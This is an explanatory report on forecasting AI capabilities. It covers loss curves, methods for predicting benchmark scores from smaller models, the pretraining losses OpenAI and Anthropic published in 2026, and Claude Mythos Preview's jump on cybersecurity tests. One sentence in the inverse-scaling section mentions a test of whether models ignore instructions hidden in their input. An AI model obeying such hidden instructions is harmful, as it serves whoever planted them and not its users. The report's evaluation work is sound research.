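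They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that were items in a list. The ordinary loss curves for these groups were smooth.

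These results support the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes, even for a single token, but they don't show that all learning is sudden. The method discards directions that don't lower the average loss, tokens that fit no group, and tokens whose loss rises in the direction under study. That last filter alone removed about half the tokens in each direction. The researchers also refined the grammatical labels by hand. A sudden change along one direction might not correspond to any new ability a user could observe.

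Other measures can reveal changes that the loss doesn't show, and they don't require analyzing the model's parameters. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found simultaneous jumps in a small model's output that were not apparent in its training or validation loss.

Applying the directional method to frontier models would take a lot of computation and frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues had to calculate the curvature of the loss repeatedly, and in the addition experiment they recorded the model every 20 steps. Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a change that took 100 steps would usually fall entirely between two of them.

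## Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

Even when a jump in ability is real, people have time to prepare if testers can predict it from smaller models. Several groups have tried this since 2022, some using only models that score no better than chance. Long-range forecasts have mostly succeeded when the smaller models already had part of the ability, or when the score being predicted had already been measured.

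### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All used the same tokenizer, kind of architecture and mixture of English and Chinese training text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or amount of training.

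Models of different sizes can reach the same loss if the smaller one is trained on more data. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 6 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 130 billion tokens, and one with 1.5 billion parameters reaches it after about 660 billion. If scores depend on loss, the two models should have the same abilities at that loss.

On eight of the benchmarks, including tests of trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, GSM8K (a set of school maths word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The 28 smaller models, which were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four, so there was no trend in their scores to extrapolate.

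The threshold also appeared under continuous measures. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the right option began to rise sharply at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved a little even at losses above the threshold, but as with LaMDA's loss on multiple-choice tasks, this does not necessarily mean the model was getting better at choosing answers.

The four tasks' shared threshold is less surprising given that two are exams and the other two are the same maths problems in different languages. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces raises the loss per token without making the model worse, so one can't compare 2.2 with, for example, the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

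Measuring every model's loss on the same text doesn't fully solve the problem. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher on HellaSwag even when their loss was worse. Across model families, the link between loss and benchmark scores can be weak. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the scores of 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. A score combining statistics on how well each model predicted worked solutions to the problems reached 0.81.

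A loss threshold is limited as a warning partly because it uses average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that a network given the losses on individual tokens can use information that the average discards. The main limit, however, is that someone has to find the threshold before it can be used as a warning, and Du and colleagues found theirs by training models that crossed it.

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

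Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how the link with compute weakens on multiple-choice tests. The calculation starts from the log-likelihood of the right option, which scales predictably, and takes three steps:

1. Convert the log-likelihood into a probability.
2. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed options.
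3. Give one point if the right option has the largest share, and none otherwise.

The second step takes the wrong options into account. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2 percent and the three wrong ones 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent. The right option has 50 percent of the total, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right option 6 percent and the wrong ones 9, 1 and 1 percent. The right option is now three times as likely, but its share of the total has dropped to 35 percent, and the model gets the question wrong.

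Schaeffer and colleagues measured this in five model families on twelve benchmarks by calculating how closely the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when they used the log-likelihood. After the second step, it was above 0.75 for only 40 percent, and using accuracy weakened the correlation further.

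The Brier score was no easier to forecast than the share from the second step. Switching to this score had made jumps disappear in the 2023 critique of emergence, so a measure can be smooth and still be hard to forecast. The team suggests fitting separate scaling laws for the wrong options, since their probabilities also tend to change with compute.

### Getting a signal from models that score near zero

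When every small model scores zero, almost any steep curve fits the data. One remedy is to make the task easier until the small models sometimes succeed, then use those scores to predict scores on the original task.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models left chance at a higher loss than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt, and more training examples moved the point further. They fitted the curve

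loss at which the ability appears = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They then extended it down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. Using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of them at chance, they predicted where models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would leave chance on four benchmarks. Each prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss.

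That tolerance covers a wide range of model sizes. The team made a separate forecast for the LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 percent. They estimated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would take about 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this forecast because that would require a larger model trained on the same data.

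Fine-tuning requires training examples, which may be hard to assemble for an ability that combines many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent. To look for a dangerous ability this way, a developer would also have to train a model on examples of it. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that further pretraining would bring or uncovers an ability the model already has.

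Repeated attempts offer another signal. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They gave Pythia models 128 problems from GSM8K and fitted

−log(pass-at-k) = E + A / compute^α

with separate constants for each k, up to 10,000 attempts. The aim was to predict the most expensive checkpoint, with 12 billion parameters, from cheaper ones. For one attempt or 100, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models with about a hundredth of its compute. The remaining error was about 10 percent of −log(pass-at-k). If the true pass rate were 3 percent, an error of that size would put the forecast between 2.1 and 4.3 percent.

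The newest approach gives the model part of the answer. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, revealed the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and measured accuracy at many hint levels. Apart from adjustments for a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · log compute + b · hint level + c))

so a hint can stand in for compute. If a certain hint helped as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, a small model's score with the hint would show what a model with 100 times the compute could do without it.

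The longest forecast used Delphi, an open series of language models, and a stronger kind of hint. The hint came from mixing the model's next-token scores with those of a second model that had the full solution in its prompt. The forecast used models trained with at most 10^20 operations and came within 3 points of the 25.9 percent that a model trained with 10^23 operations scored on GSM8K. An ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

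Random variation between training runs affects these forecasts too. With three seeds at each size below the largest, the average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 with the original single seed. The mixing method also needs a stronger model that shares the small model's tokenizer, which developers won't have for an ability that no model has yet. Solutions written by people would be enough for the two simpler hints. On Delphi, however, one of these hints gave forecasts that were much too low and the other much too high beyond a tenfold increase in compute, and only their average did well.

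When scores are near zero, it isn't always clear which of two models is better. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that scored 1.7 to 3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The ranking by average accuracy had almost nothing in common with the ranking by pass-at-50, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in 50 attempts.

### Fitting many models at once

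If small models already do better than chance, a direct fit can work well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held constant, accuracy on twelve benchmarks followed

−log(accuracy) = A / compute^α

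after they rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. If ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, a model that scores 10 percent is followed by models that score 32, 56 and 75 percent. This simple formula predicted larger models better than the usual two-stage method, which forecasts the loss or a similar measure first and then converts it into accuracy, so that errors from both stages add up. But the team fitted the formula only to runs at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the cases where a warning would be most useful.

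Few groups can afford 130 training runs. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead analyzed 77 public models from 21 families. The models' scores on eight standard benchmarks were so strongly correlated that one underlying number explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three explained about 97 percent. Within a family, the first of these numbers rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families reached higher values than others with the same compute.

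Ruan and colleagues used these numbers to predict performance on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With so many models, the jumps turned into smooth S-curves, and results from weak models were enough to predict roughly how strong ones would score. For two-digit multiplication, the typical error on stronger models was about 10 points, compared with 35 when the team used only training compute. The method is limited as a warning because predicting a new model's score on a hard task requires its scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist or someone must forecast those scores too.

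In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues asked whether such relationships last. For each benchmark, they used data from thousands of post-trained models to estimate the score that 98 percent of models with a given pretraining compute don't exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, mostly three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98 percent.

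On hard maths problems, however, the boundary for a given amount of compute kept rising. Pretrained models already scored close to the boundary on a test of broad knowledge but far below it in maths, so post-training accounts for much of a model's ability in maths. A forecast from pretraining compute alone can therefore become too low within months. Zhang and colleagues also tested only levels of compute that both periods covered, so their results provide little evidence about larger models.

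| Method | Furthest reliable forecast in tests | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 and 1.9 on two language tests | Up to 0.1 in loss |
| Direct fit (Krajewski and colleagues) | 6.7 times the compute | 2 points on average, 5.6 on GSM8K |
| Predicting worked solutions (*Forecasting Downstream Performance*) | 18 times the compute, within a training run | About half that of other methods |
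| Repeated attempts (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) | About 100 times the compute | About 10% of −log(pass-at-k) |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times the compute | 3 points |
| Public models (Ruan and colleagues) | Stronger models whose standard scores are known | About 6 to 11 points on emergent tasks |
| Capability boundaries (Zhang and colleagues) | The next few months, at the same compute | Within 2 points of the target share on four of six tasks |

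The ranges aren't fully comparable, because predicting when a score leaves chance is harder than extending a curve that is already rising.

### Scores that fall before they rise

All the formulas above assume that more compute never makes a model worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes tasks, collected through a public prize, where this assumption fails. In Memo Trap, the model has to give a famous phrase a new ending, and larger models were more likely to recite the original. Scores on this task and some others later recovered in still larger models, but the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. On a task that tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in its input, performance improved with size at first and then got worse, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

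An average score can also stay flat while scores on different questions move in opposite directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in several emergent tasks by difficulty. As models grew, scores on some groups fell and then rose, while scores on others rose and then fell. When these trends cancel out, the average barely moves until both groups improve together. Fitting easy and hard questions separately predicted a coming rise but overestimated its size, whereas an ordinary S-curve fitted to the average predicted no rise.

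Irregular scaling is common. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably with the loss. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. The share of tasks that can be forecast is probably higher, because the researchers required scores to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted S-curves as failures, although other groups have extrapolated them with some success.

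Small changes in the experiment can also alter the trend, so a failed fit sometimes results from the test or the choice of models. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction as models improved in one study but rose cleanly in another. The second study used more answer options, among other differences. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, one set of models showed no trend only because their losses were too similar.

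### Forecasts made in advance

Nearly all the errors in the table come from retrospective tests, in which researchers set aside the large model's score and try to predict it from smaller models. Hindsight can still affect the result through the choice of benchmarks. In their main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases where every model in a family scored zero, because a forecast of zero would be trivially correct. But when all the smaller models score zero, a tester doesn't know whether the next model will too, and needs to know how often the method predicts an ability that never appears.

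The most precise long-range forecast published in advance is of loss. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, Delphi's developers predicted the final loss of their largest model to within 0.2 percent, using 300 times less compute than it took to train that model. But when Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the laws held for only about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, independent samples of training runs gave very different forecasts. Very small models are also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and the team had to try about 256 combinations of settings at each size to get an accurate law.

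The furthest extrapolation of a benchmark score is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval programming problems, which used models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Snell and colleagues point out that the smaller models already had this ability to some degree. The forecast also covered only average performance, and Krajewski and colleagues note that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

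Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well, but they were based on the new models' scores on standard benchmarks. The check therefore tested whether the relationship between benchmarks would last, not whether anyone could predict a model's scores before it was trained.

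The Delphi developers also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Their smaller models all scored at chance, so they had to estimate how loss translates into accuracy from other developers' models, which had already learned the tasks. This is not possible for an ability that no model has yet. The remaining methods are fine-tuning and hints, which researchers have so far tested only against existing scores. Forecasts from fine-tuning have extended to at most about four times the compute of the models tested, so a developer whose next model uses ten times as much could pass the point where an ability appears before fine-tuning could predict it.

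## The pretraining losses OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Frontier developers rarely publish their models' pretraining losses, so outsiders have had little chance to check whether the largest models' abilities track their loss. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. But the data include models with almost the same loss and very different abilities.

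### Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly draw on the single process of training a network to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge body of data. Pachocki therefore recommends perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards.

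OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The losses are for base models, before any post-training. Raschka points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that they don't show whether a model can complete a task. Code is repetitive, so the losses are lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 and aren't comparable with it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures.

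| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The last column is e^(−log-perplexity), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens. Small differences in this column compound over long passages. A model at 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage of this code about 3 million (e^15) times the probability that GPT-4 does. GPT-4 assigns the same passage about 3,000 (e^8) times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

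Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) also reports these values and describes the model at 0.76 as unnamed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and it is lower still for OpenAI's next, unreleased model.

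### The break in February 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, plotted the 13 losses against release date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) left out OpenAI's unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

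The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. A straight line also describes the early years poorly. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, which is more than three times the fitted rate. It then stayed almost flat until the end of 2025. The curve is closer to a drop, a long plateau and another drop than to a slow trend followed by a fast one.

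The second drop is still striking, because a scaling law predicts that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. For the loss to fall faster, a developer has to increase compute more quickly, improve its data or methods, or combine several improvements.

### Could the measurement have produced the break?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact. One possible cause is that the test data comes from one company's codebase. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI also concedes that its held-out set is small. All the models predict the same tokens, so some of the noise cancels out in comparisons, but a small set from a single codebase may still be unrepresentative.

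Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides an indirect check by measuring the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. The test text was newer than the models' training data and included web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, so an emphasis on code had little effect on the overall comparison. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual datasets and OpenAI used only one.

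The tokenizer is another possible cause. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/950, or 0.96 per token. The change would hide a real improvement of about 5 percent, which could make the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerate the break. But the steep fall came two years after the switch, so the new tokenizer can't explain it.

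Anthropic's curve is better evidence that the acceleration is at least partly real, because it uses different models and different test data. METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the loss dropped sharply with the last one. But both companies measure loss on their own code, so a growing emphasis on code in training could affect both curves.

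### Two years of research at once

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fell behind in pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this as the default hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished Spud, a model that combined the research from that period. It then trained larger models in quick succession, using computing power it had accumulated.

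OpenAI's description fits this account. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman describes GPT-5.5 as the product of a two-year research effort. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five to six months apart. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was enough time for another run. Anthropic's curve fits too, because a company without a long plateau should have a smaller break.

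If the faster decline is lasting, the loss should keep falling by about 0.156 a year. If 2026 was mostly a year of catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 by November 2026, or roughly 0.05 a year. At that rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about 14 months and 0.68 in about 19. At the faster rate, it would take five and six months, and at METR's rate for the earlier years, about three and four years. These projections assume the loss falls at a constant rate, which OpenAI's hasn't done so far.

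Pachocki leans towards expecting further rapid progress, and writes that a similar wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Anthropic's experience suggests that such gains don't require enormous training runs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. If better data and methods account for much of the fall in loss, delays in building data centres would slow that fall less than one might expect. But McCandlish was describing only Anthropic's models, and OpenAI hasn't published its losses plotted against compute.

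### Equal losses and different abilities

Anthropic published its loss data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan cautions that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later and has produced large gains in ability.

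The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If one company's code contains more repeated boilerplate, for example, its models will have a lower loss without being any better. Ivanov avoided this problem by testing all the models on the same text and adjusting for differences between tokenizers.

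Losses from a single company can be compared with the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the following values. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, o1 and o3 are early reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 is a larger model without the same training in reasoning.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
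| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models, on Anthropic's scale | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. If an AECI point is about equal to a point on Epoch AI's version, scores on a benchmark of medium difficulty for these models, with the same slope as ARC-AGI, would rise from 9 to 91 percent. Plotted against pretraining loss, that rise would be almost vertical. Post-training would have caused it, and someone who watched only the loss would have had no warning.

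GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Loss still matters, though. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, the model in the table with the most similar post-training. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 likewise showed a sharp drop in loss and a clear improvement over Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's index. The comparisons are consistent with two separate sources of ability, one that lowers the loss and one that doesn't.

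Ivanov estimated the size of each. The open-weight models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

ECI = a − b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + 6.9 × (years since a fixed date)

where a and b are constants. It explained 90 percent of the variation in the models' scores on the ECI, the index from Epoch AI. The last term means that a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher at the same perplexity, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so improvement at a fixed perplexity was about half as fast as overall progress. The release date stands in for everything that changed apart from the perplexity of the base model, including post-training, so the formula can't show which of these changes mattered most.

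This makes it difficult to say at what loss an ability appears. At a fixed perplexity, two models released 18 months apart would differ by about 10 points on the ECI. If an ability appears at a given ECI score, later models will reach it at a higher loss than earlier ones did. This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss get equal scores, because they compared models trained on the same data, before any difference in post-training.

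The same distinction may explain why the break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in the ECI or METR's index. In a research note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a large number of output tokens. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens, notice a mistake and start again. This doesn't lower its measured perplexity, which depends only on how well it predicts the next token of existing code.

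Suppose better use of output tokens adds 12 index points in one year and 7 in the next, while better pretraining adds 3 and then 8. The index rises by 15 points in both years, but the loss falls much faster in the second. The index can also accelerate while the loss barely changes, as the ECI did earlier, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also connects that acceleration with reasoning models. METR presents its explanation only as a hypothesis, and says that such notes receive less review than its reports.

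Loss can also change for reasons that have little to do with ability. Kaplan objects that developers can shift it by changing the training setup or the test format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be highly capable.

### Thresholds named afterwards

Pachocki's figures could suggest that new abilities appear at particular losses, with original mathematics at about 0.76 and something comparable at 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". *Don't Worry About the Vase* quotes the remark in its discussion of the chart.

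The objection has a long history. In the online debate *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant argued that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. People were impressed by what GPT-3 could do, which a perplexity score did not describe.

Yudkowsky is right about the mathematics, as far as the published record goes. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki told journalists to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". He was right about the direction, but he didn't name an ability or a loss. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's average score on programming problems from smaller models, so it's possible to predict how well a new model will do on a chosen test. That is easier than predicting which abilities will appear at a future loss, especially abilities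 that no current model has.

A loss threshold that someone names afterwards is weak evidence of a jump in ability. Some model is always the first to achieve a given result, and its loss will look like a threshold even if the ability improves smoothly. For example, the chance of solving a certain kind of open problem in one attempt might grow tenfold whenever the loss falls by 0.05, with each attempt independent of the others.

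| Loss | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | In 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.85 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.80 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.75 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

A laboratory that makes 1,000 attempts with each model will probably report that the ability arrived at about 0.75, while one that makes 100,000 will probably report 0.85. The model does not change suddenly at either threshold. Discoveries in mathematics are particularly prone to this effect, because a result counts as new only once and people may put more effort into hard problems when a promising model becomes available.

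This doesn't show that the gain in mathematics was gradual. To find out, OpenAI could give identical post-training to base models with losses between 0.90 and 0.76, then test them on the same hard problems with the same number of attempts. The test would have to detect success rates too low for an ordinary test to pick up. OpenAI would also need several models on each side of 0.76 to separate the effect of the loss from luck in individual runs. The published chart has 13 models with different post-training, and few of them lie between the long plateau and the latest values.

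The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is different because Pachocki named it in advance. It could become a test of whether loss predicts abilities, but "further transformative capabilities" is so broad that almost any major advance would count as a success. A sharper forecast would specify a task that current models fail, the post-training to use, the success rate expected at 0.70, and what result at 0.70 would count as a failure.

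## Claude Mythos Preview and the breaks in capability trends

When a new model scores far above the trend of earlier releases, the cause may be the model, the tests or the timing of the release. The best-known case of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* reports that, compared with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, the score on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad rose from 42.3 to 97.6 percent, and the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, rose from 80.8 to 93.9 percent.

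A single improvement could account for both the olympiad and the programming gains. The blog post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the AECI rose by about 8 points, from 153 to 161. Under the index's formula, an 8-point rise would produce the olympiad result if that test's slope were 0.50, and the programming result if that test's slope were 0.16.

Anthropic restricted the model because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they could secure their own systems first. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* quotes the company as saying it needed better safeguards against dangerous outputs before it could offer such models widely. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic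 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for a jump. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

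Some observers had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because several comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the first tests, so the gap became clear only when researchers published harder ones.

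The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a similar contrast between tests, with continued improvement on self-contained security puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. One would expect this contrast if an attack succeeds only when every step goes right. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model completed it at all. But a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 35 percent of the time, so the other models may not have been as far behind as these results suggest.

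The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and the number of flaws found depends on effort as well as ability. An older model given 3.6 times its usual budget might have produced the same rise.

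Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. A clearer answer would require running old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

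### A jump or a steeper slope

A model above the trend line could be a one-time jump or the first sign of faster progress. If b is the old slope and T the date of the break, the two possibilities after T are

one-time jump: score = a + b·t + J

steeper slope: score = a + b·t + c·(t − T)

where J is the size of the jump and c the increase in the slope. Suppose the old slope is 12 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above the old line. A jump of 6 points explains this, and so does a slope that doubled six months earlier. A year later, a model should still be 6 points above the old line in the first case, but 18 points above it in the second. No analysis of the first model alone can separate them.

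Anthropic's trend line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the line. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration left out Opus 4.7 because the estimate counts only models that set a new record.

The estimate also depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break. The slope rose by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and by a factor of 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6. The second figure relies on two models released 61 days apart. An 8-point gain in that time is 48 points a year, but it would have been 24 points a year if Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later.

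A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a fair comparison has to penalize the extra parameters. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post about a different measure of progress, does this with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n · ln(sum of squared errors / n) + k · ln n

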